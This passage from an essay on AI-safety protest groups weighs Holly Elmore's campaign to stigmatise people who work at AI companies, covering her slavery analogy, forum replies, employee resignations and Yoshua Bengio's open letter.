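Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters who blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term for locking OpenAI's doors with other Stop AI members. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Kaufmyn as probably the first person to go to jail over an anti-AI protest.

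Blockades have continued. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people gathered at its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself, and police arrested four people for blocking the entrance (Focal News, *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day*, 2026). Most campaigners still avoid such tactics. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

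Elmore can defend the expulsion without giving up her model, because a movement can have a radical wing that her own organisation doesn't belong to. A split may even help, since Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might gain more if they openly dissociate themselves from the radicals. If the model is right, though, PauseAI US benefits from tactics that it forbids. Miles made a related complaint to Elmore that AI safety had so few campaigners that one group had to represent a wide range of opinion. He would rather have had proud Luddites to argue with and a separate group making claims he agreed with.

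All this depends on the public telling the groups apart, and violence makes that harder. In late 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because callers had told police that Stop AI's co-founder, Sam Kirchner, had threatened to murder people at its offices (Fortune, 2026). A 20-year-old man suspected of attacking Sam Altman's home the following April had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

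Posting on a public server doesn't show that PauseAI's campaigning led to the attack. Transformer argued that organising may make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do, and noted that decades of dire warnings about the climate had not led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. This is plausible, but one movement's record isn't enough to prove it.

The attack could still damage moderate groups. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit of a radical flank could shrink or even reverse if opponents convince the public that a movement's factions are one group. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have similar names and share some early members, so the public could confuse them more easily than the Good Food Institute and Direct Action Everywhere. Some AI safety organisations already act as if they fear this confusion. The Center for AI Safety hired John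 Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the words.

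## Is working with an AI company comparable to taking part in slavery?

In a short post from Christmas Eve 2025, *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, Elmore imagined a conversation on the Effective Altruism Forum in 1858, three years before the American Civil War. A forum member whose uncle owns slaves complains that an abolitionist is lumping everyone together. The abolitionist answers that the member could tell the uncle he is wrong, stay out of his business and join the movement. But the member trained to run a plantation, and the movement has no jobs like that. The member stays put and blames the abolitionist for ignoring "plantation etiquette".

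Forum users disliked it, and an archived copy shows the post at −23 votes.

Elmore wrote a dialogue and left readers to work out the argument, so what follows is a reconstruction. She seems to argue that AI companies are doing something gravely wrong because they put everyone's lives at risk, and that people who work for them, or stay friends with those who do, share the blame. On this reading, good manners and hopes of influence from inside protect the companies, as they once protected slaveholders. Her conclusion would be that people should attach moral stigma to taking part.

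### A possible harm and an actual one

Jesse Gainsburg, an effective altruist who focuses on animal welfare, found the post "pretty unsavory". Gainsburg often compares factory farming with slavery, but objects to this comparison because slaves really suffered and farmed animals really do, whereas AI may never cause a catastrophe, and reasonable people disagree about how likely one is.

Elmore replied that people who want to work with the AI companies on safety generally believe the risk is that serious, or say they do. This is a good answer to someone like Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic while putting a significant probability on disaster, but it doesn't answer an engineer who thinks the danger is remote.

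Elmore could have said more, because exposing people to a serious risk can be wrong even if nothing happens. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged everyone else on the road. Elmore reasoned this way in Liron Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. She put the chance of catastrophe at 50 to 60 per cent, but said the risk would be intolerable even if catastrophe were less likely than not. When Shapira suggested that the companies' past gambles had turned out well, since people now have very useful AI, she compared this to surviving 50 rounds of Russian roulette.

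Slavery is still a poor comparison, because a slaveholder profited from the harm itself, while an AI company would gain nothing from a catastrophe that also killed its staff. The companies' conduct is closer to recklessness, and Elmore herself calls it "criminally irresponsible". The difference affects how much blame each employee deserves, because a person can work at an AI company and honestly believe that the risk is small, whereas nobody could manage a plantation without knowing that it held slaves.

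### Abolitionists who owned slaves

Elmore doubted that effective altruists would have opposed slavery, because many of them aren't vegetarians and don't donate to animal charities. Eric Neyman thought this set the bar too high. An abolitionist is someone who would vote to abolish slavery, so the equivalent today is someone who would vote to outlaw factory farms, which Neyman thought most effective altruists would do. Giving up meat is more like refusing to buy anything made by slaves, which very few people did.

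If Neyman's definition is right, Elmore's title is probably wrong. But the abolitionist in her dialogue wants more than a vote from the forum member, who would have to give up a career and confront a relative. Neyman's point about slave-made goods suggests that few people would have done that.

Ben West thought the forum member sounded rather like a real abolitionist, and cited the New York Manumission Society, founded in 1785. More than half its members owned slaves, usually a few household servants. A committee proposed a timetable for members to free them, but the proposal failed. Elmore answered that manumission means letting individual slaves go, which isn't the same as abolishing slavery. She likened the timetable to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and said that neither problem should be left to "the whims of the guilty parties".

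She was right about the timetable but wrong about the society, which from its first year lobbied for a state law to end slavery. Its first president, John Jay, owned five slaves. In 1799, as governor of New York, he signed a law freeing children born to slaves from that July onwards, although they had to serve their mothers' owners until they were 25 or 28. A second law, in 1817, set a date for freeing the others, and about 10,000 people became free in 1827.

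Slaveholders helped to abolish slavery in their own state, New York, but it took them 42 years, and the number of slaves in New York City rose by 23 per cent during the 1790s. They also stayed out of the national argument, and the New York society did nothing when Quakers and the Pennsylvania abolitionists petitioned the first Congress.

Some of the society's methods would suit Elmore. It kept a list of people involved in the slave trade and urged members to boycott them. It also sent members to newspaper offices to warn publishers against printing advertisements for slaves. People compromised by a practice can evidently help to end it, but the society's members did so by changing the law, and their reliance on each other's promises failed. The closest parallel at an AI company would be an employee who campaigns for a law to restrain the company, rather than one who trusts its commitments.

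### Callouts

Elmore had been making the same accusation without the historical comparison. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, she wrote that effective altruism had a serious courage problem. She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing the AI companies, and she thought many of them cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world. She also wrote that "it should hurt to work with AI companies."

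Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, agreed with "the gist" of what Elmore said about courage and had struggled with it himself, especially while he worked there. He wrote that money, status and peer pressure strongly affect people, including those who think they are immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the companies when doing so improves safety, said that policy specialists were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. Kran doubted that people who had hidden their opinions on the way to power would find anyone listening once they got there.

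Others thought she was blaming too many people. One commenter, Denkenberger, guessed that most effective altruists opposed a pause because they thought it would increase the risk, but also opposed the companies' racing and lobbying. On this view, Elmore should be disappointed only in the minority who want to speed AI up. She replied that the effective altruists who had let her down were the influential ones, in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington.

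The two also disagreed about Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk who had argued against an early pause. Elmore said Shulman had since told her that he meant only a unilateral pause. Denkenberger quoted him as saying that a pause would achieve more later and that political effort should go to other measures first, though he might think differently about a binding agreement among the great powers. A person can hold that view without being a coward, and calling them one gives them no reason to change their mind.

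Her "Sellout" reply to Carlsmith came five months later. By her account, his long post gave every reason not to join Anthropic and then concluded that joining could still do good. She told Shapira that setting out the case against a choice doesn't excuse making it, particularly for a moral philosopher. She also thought his arrival reassured other employees that they had been right to join, because effective altruists loved him. She guessed that he joined because working on Claude, Anthropic's AI, was too exciting to miss.

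Elmore wrote two essays defending this practice in June 2026. In the subtitle of the first, *On callouts*, she presents hesitation as a betrayal of the whole world for the comfort of the people building dangerous AI. In the subtitle of the second, she accuses everyone she has called out of "a conscious deal with the devil". That accusation is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, in which the pressure works on people who don't notice it. It is also hard to reconcile with Elmore's own explanation to Shapira that callouts are for people who are letting themselves be deluded, because someone who has knowingly sold out has no delusion to correct.

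Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, supports much of what Elmore does. He thought she was right to tell people that joining an AI company is wrong, but that she shouldn't guess at their motives. For example, she had suggested that the policy analyst Dean Ball joined OpenAI only because he couldn't get into Anthropic, and Shapira said she couldn't know that. Elmore replied, "The benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on." She said a polite question gets a rehearsed answer about ten years in AI safety, whereas an insult might make people examine themselves.

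Elmore's own examples suggest that criticism often doesn't make people reflect. She criticised Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, for saying AI would probably kill everyone while gushing about Claude. He complained that the criticism was excessive, and she told Shapira that he didn't seem to have reflected on it.

Shapira then asked why she had spared him, since he also gushes about Claude and owns shares in Google. Elmore said that investing in AI was "playing with fire" and morally corrupting, but that he didn't promote new models the way Mowshowitz did. When he asked whether she was going easy on him because they had known each other for years, she said she might be. The forum member has much the same difficulty with the uncle.

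### Judging the job or the person

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, makes a separate case for stigma in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had urged people to be braver about saying how dangerous they think AI is, and Miller responded that they should also be braver about condemning people.

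Miller's main argument is that campaigners lose credibility if they say the industry is endangering everyone's children but won't condemn anyone in it. People denounce anyone who threatens their children and rally others against them, so holding back makes the threat sound unreal. He adds that social groups have always used shame to enforce cooperation. He would ostracise AI developers, investors and apologists, and even safety staff at the companies, then offer them a way back if they blow the whistle on their employers and join the fight.

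One commenter accepted that the work was evil but not that everyone doing it was evil. He or she cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for some hooligans to die, and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. The commenter argued that calling people evil cuts off communication and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller answered that safety experts had been talking politely to AI developers for a decade without success, and that the companies now paid people enough to ignore their consciences.

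Another participant, who had protested outside AI companies, wanted working at them to carry a stigma but worried about wrongly condemning someone's character. They asked for a guide to holding a moral line without destroying every friendship. Condemning the job but not the person's character is a workable middle position. It keeps most of Miller's argument about credibility, because a campaigner who condemns the job can still sound serious about the danger.

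Elmore has moved the other way. On Shapira's podcast she compared employees who say someone else would build the technology anyway with Nazis who said they were following orders. She also imagined a world that pauses AI, realises how dangerous it was, and tries the people responsible for something that wasn't a crime when they did it, as the Allies did at Nuremberg. She thought it would be just to imprison people who had knowingly taken the risk, although she proposed no particular law and said it might be worth offering leniency in return for cooperation. She mainly wanted employees to imagine the trial and leave. Shapira would rather pass a law first and punish people who break it afterwards.

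In the thread under Miller's plea, an alignment researcher at OpenAI had already objected to such a comparison. Commenters had been discussing whether Adolf Eichmann was evil or merely a careerist, and one hinted that AI staff resembled him. The researcher, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, called the comparison abhorrent, said it gave no reason to talk to the people making it, and doubted that stigma would work. The researcher would be a valuable recruit for Elmore's side, as someone who takes the risk seriously and was still reading what critics wrote.

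An argument over Elmore's callouts of AI company employees also more or less ended her relationship with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an ally who shares her goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, also calls for an international treaty. By Elmore's account, he likened her criticism to executing prisoners of war and said he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. She told Shapira that she was only making people feel shame, from a distance, for something they were in fact doing.

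### Does influence from inside work?

If insiders could make AI companies much safer, stigma would do harm by driving them out. Elmore thinks the claim that they have such influence is mostly an excuse. She calls it the "Anthropic defense" because employees say the alternative to their joining would be worse, and they choose what the alternative is. She points to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which set out safety measures the company would take as its models became more capable. Evan Hubinger, who works there, had told her that conditional commitments like these were the way to pause. She says Anthropic dropped them twice and Hubinger stayed.

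Yet Elmore also told Shapira that some of Anthropic's decisions seem designed to appease its staff, such as speaking favourably about a pause when employees start to doubt the company. If so, worried employees have some power over the company. Shapira suggested that recruits use this power openly by refusing to join unless they could say in public that somebody should stop the company. If enough recruits made the same demand, they would be something like a union. Elmore wished people would do this.

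Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* discusses a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This resembles the Manumission Society's lobbying more than its failed timetable, since the signatories wanted governments involved. Mowshowitz notes that the letter asks for preparation and doesn't call for anyone to slow down now.

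Leaving can have more effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back one bill. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

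Coxon's resignation supports Elmore's advice to quit, but not her view that safety-minded people should never have joined. The letter spread so widely partly because its author was an insider, and the colleagues who backed it could do so as insiders only because they had stayed. It also prompted Joe Benton to speak up. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explains that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Benton had left two weeks earlier to continue safety work without an AI company's salary at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

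### Who would leave?

Stigma could help by making it harder for AI companies to hire. But Elmore's version most affects people who already care what AI safety campaigners think. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 20 of them fear extinction. Callouts lead ten of them to quit, and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried. It still has 100 researchers, but only half as many who might object to a dangerous decision or warn the public about it.

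Elmore could reply that the 20 weren't objecting to much, and that their good reputations helped the company recruit the rest. She may be right, particularly about someone as admired as Carlsmith. But stigma would slow the company only if it reached the other 80 or made them hard to replace. That would take disapproval from the wider public, including the researchers' friends and families, and a quarrel among effective altruists can't produce that.

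Callouts may also make insiders less frank. Carlsmith drew Elmore's anger partly because he admitted the danger in detail and took the job anyway, and she thinks prison would be just for people who take risks they openly acknowledge. Elmore also attacks executives who treat AI as an ordinary business, so keeping quiet about the risk doesn't guarantee that an insider will escape her criticism. But an employee could still reasonably conclude that it is wiser not to mention the risk, and campaigners need employees to mention it.

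Chris Leong, commenting under Elmore's posts on courage, agreed that many people lacked it, particularly in AI governance. But Leong thought shouting at them worked best when someone had mapped out a clear and realistic alternative, and otherwise caused strife for little gain. Benton's move to METR is an example of such an alternative, whereas the abolitionist in Elmore's analogy offers the would-be plantation manager more honour but no job.

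In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, made the same request as Elmore in a very different tone. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. Nothing suggests that Elmore's campaign prompted it. Bengio admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time.

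Bengio's description of himself is much like what Elmore believes about people at Anthropic. It supports her view that clever people can talk themselves into continuing work they love. It gives less support to her view that shame will get them to stop, since Bengio says the release of ChatGPT made his position impossible to maintain.
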